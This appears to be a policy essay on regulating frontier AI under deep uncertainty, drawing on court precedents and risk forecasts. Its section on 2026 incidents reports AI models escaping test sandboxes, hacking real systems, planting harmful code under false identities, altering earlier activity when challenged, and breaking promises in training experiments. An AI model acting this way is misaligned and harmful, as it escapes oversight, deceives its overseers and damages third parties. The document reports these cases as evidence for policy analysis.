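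Robust decision-making would replace the method of choosing the plan with the highest expected value, which was used in the 1980s to try to save the Sumatran rhino. As Sprenger (2012) describes in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, scientists used expert estimates to compare several plans, and captive breeding scored highest. Conservationists adopted it, with disastrous results. The plan was especially vulnerable to accidents in the captive population, and the experts may have underestimated how likely such accidents were. One failure doesn't prove the choice was unreasonable at the time, or that a more robust plan would have saved more rhinos, but it shows how much can depend on a single uncertain estimate. Sprenger argues that precaution should mean checking whether a conclusion holds across very different models, so that a government dismisses a hazard only when it is negligible in most of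 them.

### Proposals for AI policy

Several writers have proposed using these methods for AI, but so far they have produced plans rather than finished analyses. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series for AI governance researchers, introduces the methods and describes how the field might use them.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, June 2026) proposes an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures for think tanks to test their policies against. The futures would combine events such as a blockade of Taiwan, the loss of its chip factories and changes of government elsewhere. Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, but warns that think tanks sharing one model might all make the same mistake, and that AI companies could use it to predict what their critics would do. Drescher also warns that governments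 and companies may keep important developments secret, so the signal to change course might arrive only when it was already time to act.

Mengesha's March 2026 paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision-making as an alternative to disputed forecasts but doesn't include such an analysis. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use their capability thresholds as triggers. But each company's triggers are internal and cover one type of danger at a time. They don't specify what other companies, cloud providers or governments should do if, for example, a model copied itself outside its developer's control but failed to improve itself further.

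Mengesha proposes a public registry to fill this gap. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and each company or agency would file a plan stating what would trigger it to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger occurred.

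Companies have reasons to resist published triggers, which limit their freedom to respond to competitors, and someone has to pay to keep the indicators up to date. Overly sensitive triggers cause false alarms, which create pressure to relax the standard, while triggers that aren't sensitive enough let harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha also warns that organizations could file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out.

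Jones's economic simulations, described earlier, come closer to a completed analysis. An RDM analyst could search the 10 million runs for combinations of assumptions that make safety spending pointless, without deciding how likely each combination is.

A full RDM study of a strict AI rule would also need a model of how the rule affects the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has a tested one. RDM allows analysts to use several rival models, but if all of them left out the same danger, running them thousands of times wouldn't reveal it. Mengesha's registry could start without such a model. It would need only scenarios, organizations willing to file plans, a body to review the plans and regular exercises to test them.

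## What must a regulator show in court?

A regulator can use any of these methods to choose a sensible rule and still lose in court. In 2012 the EPA limited mercury and other hazardous pollutants from American power plants. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and bring benefits worth $37 billion to $90 billion, including up to 11,000 fewer early deaths. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against the agency because it had treated cost as irrelevant when it first decided to regulate power plants. They did not find that the rule did more harm than good.

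American judges reviewing a safety rule ask whether a statute gives the agency the power to make it, and whether the agency reached its decision rationally from the evidence it had. They aren't supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice.

### Lead in gasoline

In the early 1970s most American gasoline contained lead, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Lead is poisonous at high concentrations, but scientists couldn't isolate the effect of the lead from cars. People also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Everyone breathed the lead from cars, so scientists had no unexposed group for comparison. The harm might take a lifetime to appear, and giving people large doses to speed up the research would have been unethical.

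The Clean Air Act let the EPA control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, arguing that the EPA first had to prove actual harm. Two of three appeal judges agreed, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four.

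In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that "endanger" must mean something less than actual harm, because a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Elsewhere in the Clean Air Act, Congress had required an "adverse effect" before the EPA could list a pollutant, which suggested that Congress had chosen the weaker word "endanger" on purpose. The companies argued that the harm must at least be probable, but the judges replied that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can count. The break-even formula works the same way, but the judges put no numbers on the trade-off.

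Ethyl Corporation wanted the EPA to judge the lead from cars in isolation. The judges imagined a person who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air, which is harmless by itself, and another 30 from food. The total of 60 is a definite threat to health. An agency that had to consider each source alone could never regulate either one.

The EPA could rely on incomplete data, trends and theory, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". It had published three reviews of the evidence, discussed studies on both sides and asked for comments. It had also chosen a gradual reduction instead of a ban, which the majority thought suited a risk that was still uncertain.

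### Benzene at work

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. It estimated that companies would spend about $266 million on equipment, roughly $200 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that to lower the exposure of about 35,000 workers.

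The Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. The law allowed OSHA to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that the old limit left workers with a significant risk, and it had shown only that nobody could rule out a risk. In a part of the opinion that only three justices supported, Stevens added that OSHA had to show a significant risk was more likely than not.

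Stevens illustrated "significant" with examples rather than defining it with a number. A one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing gasoline vapour is. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career that comes to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. OSHA could have argued that even the risk estimated by the industry was significant. Instead it dismissed the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective limit anyway.

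A significant risk can still be very expensive to remove. If the witness was right, the rule would have prevented at most one death every three years, and its yearly expenses alone would have come to more than $100 million per death prevented. One of the five justices, Lewis Powell, would have required OSHA to show that the costs were reasonable in relation to the benefits. The following year, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust and held that the same law did not require that comparison. In 1987 OSHA set the benzene limit at 1 part per million after all, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk.

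The benzene decision allowed OSHA to regulate without waiting for deaths. Stevens accepted that the agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and could require monitoring at exposures below the limit to check whether the limit was low enough. The EPA had won the lead case partly because it called the risk significant and explained why. OSHA's policy, by contrast, would have applied in the same way to thousands of suspected carcinogens, however small the risk from each.

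### An optimistic guess about nuclear waste

Judges can also be lenient when an agency assumes that something is safe. In the 1970s the NRC told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that nobody could be sure of this, and an appeals court agreed that the boards should be able to consider the uncertainty.

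In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NRC. The agency had disclosed what could go wrong, including water entering the salt beds where it expected to bury the waste. Its staff had estimated that a large enough meteor would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. The agency assumed that no waste would escape after the site was sealed, but this was one entry in a table that was pessimistic elsewhere. Another entry was based on all the radioactive gases in spent fuel escaping before the site was sealed.

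The justices said that courts must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. They left it to Congress, the agencies it empowers, the states and the public to decide whether to rely on nuclear power. Their deference didn't make the prediction correct. The NRC had called the evidence that a suitable site would be found "tentative but favorable", but the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors.

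An agency that wanted to leave a dangerous technology unregulated could rely on the same deference from the courts. The lead and benzene cases show how early a regulator may act, but neither decision would require a reluctant regulator to act.

### Cost, and who interprets the law

The power plant case depended on the meaning of a law that told the EPA to regulate the plants' hazardous pollutants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that nobody would call it appropriate to spend billions of dollars for a few dollars of benefit. The EPA argued that it could consider cost later, when deciding how strict to be. Scalia compared this to deciding to buy a Ferrari without considering the price because one will consider it when choosing the sound system.

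The EPA could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million a year of the benefits from cutting the hazardous pollutants. Nearly all of the $37 billion to $90 billion in benefits came from reducing other pollutants at the same time. The majority refused to count those benefits because the EPA had said they played no part in its decision to regulate. A court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the EPA had considered cost repeatedly while writing the limits. The agency took cost into account in a new finding in 2016 and again concluded that regulation was appropriate.

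The U.S. Supreme Court did not require a formal analysis with a dollar value for every effect. An agency that can't estimate a probability could therefore probably satisfy this test with a break-even analysis, if it did the analysis before deciding. Other statutes bar agencies from considering cost, as the Clean Air Act does for some air-quality standards.

Until 2024, agencies also had an advantage in disputes about what a statute meant. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when they preferred another. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after owners of herring boats challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for the observers who monitor their catch. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn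 from the agency's view.

The change matters less for disputes about science, because the same decision confirms that judges should still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, distinguishes scientific expertise, as in the nuclear waste case, from an agency's knowledge of what its own statute means. If the lead case came up today, judges would interpret "will endanger" without deferring to the EPA, but would still defer to it on how much lead harms a child. The EPA would probably win on the interpretation too, since the 1976 majority thought the plain meaning of the word supported the agency.

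Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term. One of the Court's examples is a law that requires any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the NRC defines it, to be reported to the NRC. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that *Chevron* was never the source of an agency's power to set standards that Congress had delegated to it. It is less clear how broadly judges will read such delegations. Mulvey (2026), who was a lawyer for the boat owners, finds only preliminary signs in the Supreme Court's first decisions applying *Loper Bright* (*A New Age Dawns on First Street*).

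### Antibiotics in animal feed

European judges have dealt more directly with the precautionary principle because it is part of EU law. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made one of the drugs, virginiamycin, sued. In 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban during the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in a press release that the spread of resistance could leave doctors unable to treat some infections.

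Pfizer lost in 2002. The judges held that the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious the harm would be. But it could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on "mere conjecture", according to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment. Experts had to assess the risk first. The judges also rejected zero risk as a goal, according to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education carried as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Nobody can prove that a product will never do harm, so a regulator who demanded such proof could ban any product.

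The EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk in Denmark, the country that had asked for a ban. The judges let the Council disagree with the committee, but only because the Council gave scientific reasons of comparable quality. Politicians could then decide how much risk was acceptable.

In Europe, courts can also apply the precautionary principle against a regulator that is too lenient. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the principle as a limit on the wide discretion of EU institutions. In 2007 the same court annulled the European Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat because the Commission had not dealt properly with evidence of harm. By contrast, the American justices in the nuclear waste case asked only whether the NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainty.

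### Hormones in beef

A safety rule that keeps out imports may also have to satisfy trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, in force since 1995, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as pests and contaminated food. A government must base these rules on a risk assessment, but Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient. It must then look for more information and review the rule within a reasonable time.

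The United States and Canada used the agreement to challenge Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe defended the ban as precautionary but didn't invoke Article 5.7, because it regarded the ban as permanent. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against it. The judges accepted that Article 5.7 reflects the precautionary principle, but held that the principle does not remove the duty to assess the risk. A government need not quantify the risk and may rely on a respected minority of scientists. But Europe's studies dealt with the hormones in general, not with the residues left in meat, and the theoretical uncertainty that remains about any substance was not enough to justify the ban.

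Europe kept the ban, and the United States and Canada imposed extra tariffs on European goods. In 2003 Europe made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others while it looked for more evidence. The Appellate Body reviewed the dispute again in 2008 but did not settle whether the provisional bans met Article 5.7. The governments eventually compromised on a quota for hormone-free beef.

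Article 5.7 would not apply to most AI rules, which do not concern food or pests. But a legislature could adopt a similar provision, under which a regulator may act on weak evidence if it keeps looking for better evidence and reconsiders the rule.

### A safety rule for frontier AI

Congress can act on much less evidence than an agency can. When it regulates business, judges usually ask only whether they can conceive of a rational purpose for the law. In 1993 the Supreme Court said that a legislature may rely on "rational speculation" without data. Congress therefore would not have to prove that any frontier model is dangerous before requiring developers to test them. Judges would be stricter if a law restricted speech, and developers might argue that a ban on publishing a model's code does so.

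An agency that tried to impose the same tests under an old statute would have a harder time. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and a licensing system for AI could easily be one. The wording of a new statute would also determine what the agency had to show:

| If Congress allowed rules for AI models that... | the agency would have to show... |
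|---|---|
| "will endanger" the public | a significant risk, judged by both its probability and its severity |
| are "reasonably necessary" for safety | that models pose a significant risk under existing rules, and that the new rule would reduce it |
| are "appropriate and necessary" | that it also considered cost before deciding to regulate |
| address a "catastrophic risk", as the agency defines it | that its definition stays within the power Congress gave it |

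Congress could also require developers to prove that their models are safe, as it has required of the makers of some other products. Stevens noted that Congress had not done this for workplace chemicals, so the burden of proof stayed with OSHA. An agency would be unwise to reverse that burden without clear words in the statute.

To require stronger safeguards on models that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the agency would need test results showing what the models add to the help people can already get, and expert evidence on which steps of an attack the models would make easier. Developers might reply that textbooks and laboratories matter more than any model. Under the reasoning in the lead case, the agency could answer that the models add significantly to a danger with several sources. Experts would disagree about the size of the risk, but that alone would not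 defeat the rule if the agency explained why it relied on the more cautious experts.

The agency would also need evidence that the safeguards work and an estimate of their cost, including the value of the research they would delay. It should publish the assumptions that matter most and answer the strongest objections before issuing the rule, because its lawyers can't supply better reasons afterwards.

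A costly rule against dangers that nobody can yet describe would be much harder to justify. An agency that said only that a more capable model might do something unforeseen would be in OSHA's position, since it could say the same about every new model. The agency would have a better chance of defending a cheaper rule that required developers to monitor their models and report accidents. Developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, so an agency without the power to demand it might never build the record needed for a stricter rule.

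## What is known about the probability of an AI catastrophe?

An agency defending an AI rule in court would have to explain how serious the danger is, and much of the evidence consists of people's estimates. These estimates mainly concern two kinds of catastrophe. One is misuse, in which someone uses a model to make a biological weapon or to attack power grids and other vital systems. Few people who know how to make a biological weapon want to use one, but a capable model could give that knowledge to people who do. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend and the developers can't stop it.

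### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They spent months making estimates and could earn money by persuading each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Their estimates for an AI catastrophe were 12% and 2.1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Karger, one of the researchers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

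Few people changed their minds during the tournament. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and that their discussions barely narrowed the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has since checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. AI had progressed much faster than either group expected. In July 2025 it reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was. The results therefore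 give little reason to favour the experts' higher estimates of risk.

Surveys have produced a similar spread. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because some gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these researchers with the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer to a similar question was around 50%. The audience answered more than two years later, and people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two ways of asking when AI could do people's jobs gave median dates more than 69 years apart.

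Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists about the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, the specialists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, then had two chances to revise their answers after seeing other people's answers and reasons. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Assuming no new precautions, the specialists on average gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and about a 17% chance of one from AI systems with the wrong goals. With "pragmatic" precautions, the figures fell to 12% and 9%. These reductions give regulators a rough guess at what a rule could achieve, but Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the precautions, so each specialist may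 have imagined different ones.

A newer panel gave lower short-term estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16% for the experts. The specialists in the other study gave a higher figure for weapons and cyberattacks alone, although their threshold was 1 million deaths. The difference may be partly because they also counted damage to institutions, rated only the risks they worked on, and in some cases had volunteered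 for the study.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers depended on how capable AI becomes by 2030:

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

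People disagree less about misuse. In a comment on *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that experts and superforecasters had so far agreed fairly closely on biological and cyber risks from AI.

Some people who build AI give much higher numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was a personal view and that Hubinger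 considered the risk from existing models low. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

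Staff at AI developers have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't. But their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are personal judgments, and journalists are more likely to quote an alarming number than a reassuring one.

### No reference class and no theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They say a government that restricts what people may do because of a probability owes those people an explanation of where the number came from.

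Past experience is one possible basis for estimating a probability. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with many deaths as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

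A good theory can help people estimate the risk of a disaster they have never experienced. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory relates progress in AI to the chance of losing control of it.

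Without experience or theory, a forecaster has to guess. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Their written reasons rarely included a quantitative model. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

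### Detecting an inflated estimate

People may trust a weather forecaster who can't explain a forecast because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't help with rare disasters, because habitually overestimating their probability would have little effect on the record.

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, predict separate sets of events. Both know the true probabilities of their events, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance.

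The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. When an event's true probability p is below 1%, G's expected score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)². The average of this difference over values of p from 0 to 0.01 is 0.01²/3, or about 0.000033. Only one event in a hundred has a probability that low, so the average difference over all events is about 0.00000033.

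Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, so after N forecasts the typical random difference between the two averages is √(0.1/N). Shrinking that to 0.00000033 takes about 900 billion forecasts. They say it takes roughly a trillion, or a hundred million under another common scoring method, the logarithmic score.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events, so luck affects each score separately. If they predict the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then give F a 95% chance of the better score. If every question is about an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 are enough. A large exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and is right, there is only a 5% chance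 that none of them happens.

Researchers could therefore test whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events in general, but not whether that person overestimates the risk of extinction by AI, because there aren't 300 similar events to ask about. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the case that matters most to them, but the reason is this lack of similar events rather than the mathematics of scoring.

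They also argue that scoring rewards high guesses. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so someone unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to answer near the top of the range. But such an answer is correct if the two values seem equally likely, because their average is about 0.5% and a regulator needs the average to calculate expected loss.

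### Estimating the risk in parts

The law professor Tokson (2024) replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. Because parts of an unprecedented event can have precedents, Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each part and multiplying them. For AI to cause extinction, someone must build a system more capable than people, its goals must conflict with theirs, and it must then wipe them out. For the first part, computers already beat people at chess and Go. For the second, an AI system trained to sort data quickly deleted all of it. For the third, people have driven many less capable species extinct.

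Published estimates can supply some of the probabilities in this calculation. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters give an 80% chance that AI with general, human-level abilities will arrive. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance that conventional methods of aligning and controlling AI fundamentally fail at 20–30%, according to a news digest by MINT Lab, a research group. Multiplying 80% by 25%, the midpoint of Christiano's range, gives a 20% chance that such AI arrives and these methods fail. The chance of extinction is then 0.2% if such a failure has a 1% chance of causing it, and 10% if it has a 50% chance.

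This calculation combines estimates that people made for different purposes, so neither total is a forecast. But it shows that most of the disagreement can come from a single part of the risk, in this case the one with the weakest precedents. People drove other species extinct over centuries, and those species couldn't study the danger or switch it off. Splitting up the risk shows researchers which part most needs evidence, even though it doesn't produce a reliable number.

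Tokson also relies on a survey and reports that most AI experts in it gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. Answers vary with how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey described above, the median was 5%, so at most half could have answered 10% or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites 38% for a differently worded question.

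Defenders of forecasting argue that people who refuse to give a number still have an estimate. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" may mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a number would make any disagreement clear. Forecasters can also say in advance which events would change their estimates, and by how much.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk, but that prediction also lacks a reference class or a tested theory. They leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify the numbers. This view of the burden of proof is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

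Their warning about precision still holds. If the tournament's median extinction probabilities are spread evenly over the years to 2100, they come to about 0.05% a decade for superforecasters and 0.4% for AI experts, and nobody has shown which group is right. In Jones's economic model, safety spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.33% a decade, so the AI experts' median would justify it and the superforecasters' median would not.

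A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another difficulty. A regulator needs the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, but most forecasts leave open what governments and companies will do. If forecasters expect people to deflect an approaching asteroid, they will give a low chance of impact, but the deflection mission is still needed. A low forecast for AI may likewise assume the precautions that the regulator is considering.

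### Putting a price on imagined disasters

All these forecasts are about harms that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find others. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. A team of writers would invent detailed scenarios to move events out of the last group, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how often each scenario would happen and how much it would cost.

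The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material in central Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. Although no such attack has happened, the insurers could work out which properties and workers they covered in the area.

The model adds up the expected annual costs of the scenarios. If a scenario happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, its expected cost is λ × ξ a year. Suppose the writers produce two scenarios, and underwriters expect one every 200 years at a cost of $40 billion and the other every 1,000 years at $500 billion. The expected costs are $200 million and $500 million a year, for a total of $700 million a year.

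An analyst who does no organized speculation still has a probability π of thinking of each scenario, and so misses (1 − π) × λ × ξ per scenario on average. If π is 30%, the analyst's estimate averages $210 million and leaves out $490 million.

Carpenter and colleagues want to keep writers and underwriters separate because a vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who didn't write the story are freer to give it a frequency close to zero. The method can therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected risks. The stories may be useful even if the prices are wrong, since a government could use a detailed one to find a step it could block.

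But the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, which may also be wrong. If the underwriters overestimated the frequency of both events fivefold, the true expected cost is $140 million, and the careless analyst's $210 million is closer to it than the underwriters' $700 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimates of losses but assume that these average out to zero. Insurers normally correct such errors by comparing their estimates with claims, but there are no claims for AI disasters that are only hypothetical.

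The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because the Treasury asked for the losses and not for the probability of the attack. That probability depends on how broadly the scenario is defined. A bomb at one street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of occurring, so underwriters would have to price a group of similar attacks and decide how broad to make it. If two groups overlap, they would count some losses twice.

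Carpenter and colleagues list further limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, but a newly discovered weakness can lead to several attacks in a row, and a failed power grid can bring down banks and transport. Criminals could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system with harmful goals might avoid whatever people had prepared for, so some scenarios should stay secret. The scenario writers will also fail to imagine some disasters, however long they work.

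### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as CBS News reported. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet during tests and broken into real computer systems. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* notes that testers had deliberately removed the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and that mistakes in setting up the test environments contributed.

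The UK government's AI Security Institute produced figures closer to a rate. According to MINT Lab, it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs the models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, a model invented false identities to get harmful code into a real software project, then altered its earlier activity when someone challenged it. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert.

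Laboratory experiments help explain such behaviour. OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research trained versions of a model on documents describing what its graders valued. A late version with no safety training broke a promise in 87% of trials after training on documents describing graders who wanted the task finished, and in 9% after training on documents describing graders who wanted honesty.

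These results make one part of the loss-of-control scenario much harder to dismiss, because models have deceived people and escaped restrictions without anyone asking them to. But the institute's figure of 8% of runs can't be applied to ordinary use, because the institute chose a hacking task, allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

There is less public evidence about misuse. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference. Models have improved so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

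None of the 2026 incidents became a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence of safety. Even if each of the institute's ten runs had carried a 26% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 5% chance that all ten would end without one. The true chance was probably far lower, but we can't tell from the count alone how much lower. With 20 such incidents a year, the yearly risk would be about 2% if one in a thousand became a catastrophe, and about 0.002% if one in a million did. Nobody knows how the frequency of AI incidents falls as they become more severe, so we can't extrapolate from small incidents to large ones as astronomers can with asteroid impacts.

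That relationship may also change as models improve. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a more capable group of AI agents, no better aligned than those in the Hugging Face attack, could have done catastrophic damage. Common Dreams quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers can check part of this prediction by measuring new models' abilities on closed networks. It is much harder to test how often models would attempt such an attack in ordinary use, and whether people would notice in time.

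## Does the case for earthquake codes carry over to frontier AI?

Nobody can say when an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Nobody can date the next great earthquake in San Francisco either, and builders there still have to prepare for it. The argument for making them do so has five premises:

- A large earthquake would do severe harm.
- The chance of one during a building's life is not negligible.
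- Engineers have a remedy that works.
- The remedy is cheap compared with the losses it prevents.
- People who waited for a date would act too late.

In California, good evidence supports all five premises. Harm, probability, remedy and cost are also the terms of the break-even formula, so strong evidence on one can make up for weak evidence on another. In Memphis, seismologists' estimates of the probability differed by a factor of a thousand, but the code was cheap enough to be worth having if the official estimate was about right. A government could defend strict AI rules in the same way, even if some premises are weaker for AI.

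### A hazard with no record

An AI catastrophe could do more harm than any earthquake. An earthquake damages one region, and people elsewhere can send help. An engineered virus, or an AI system that nobody controls, could damage every country at once. If such a catastrophe is possible at all, its severity strengthens the case for strict rules.

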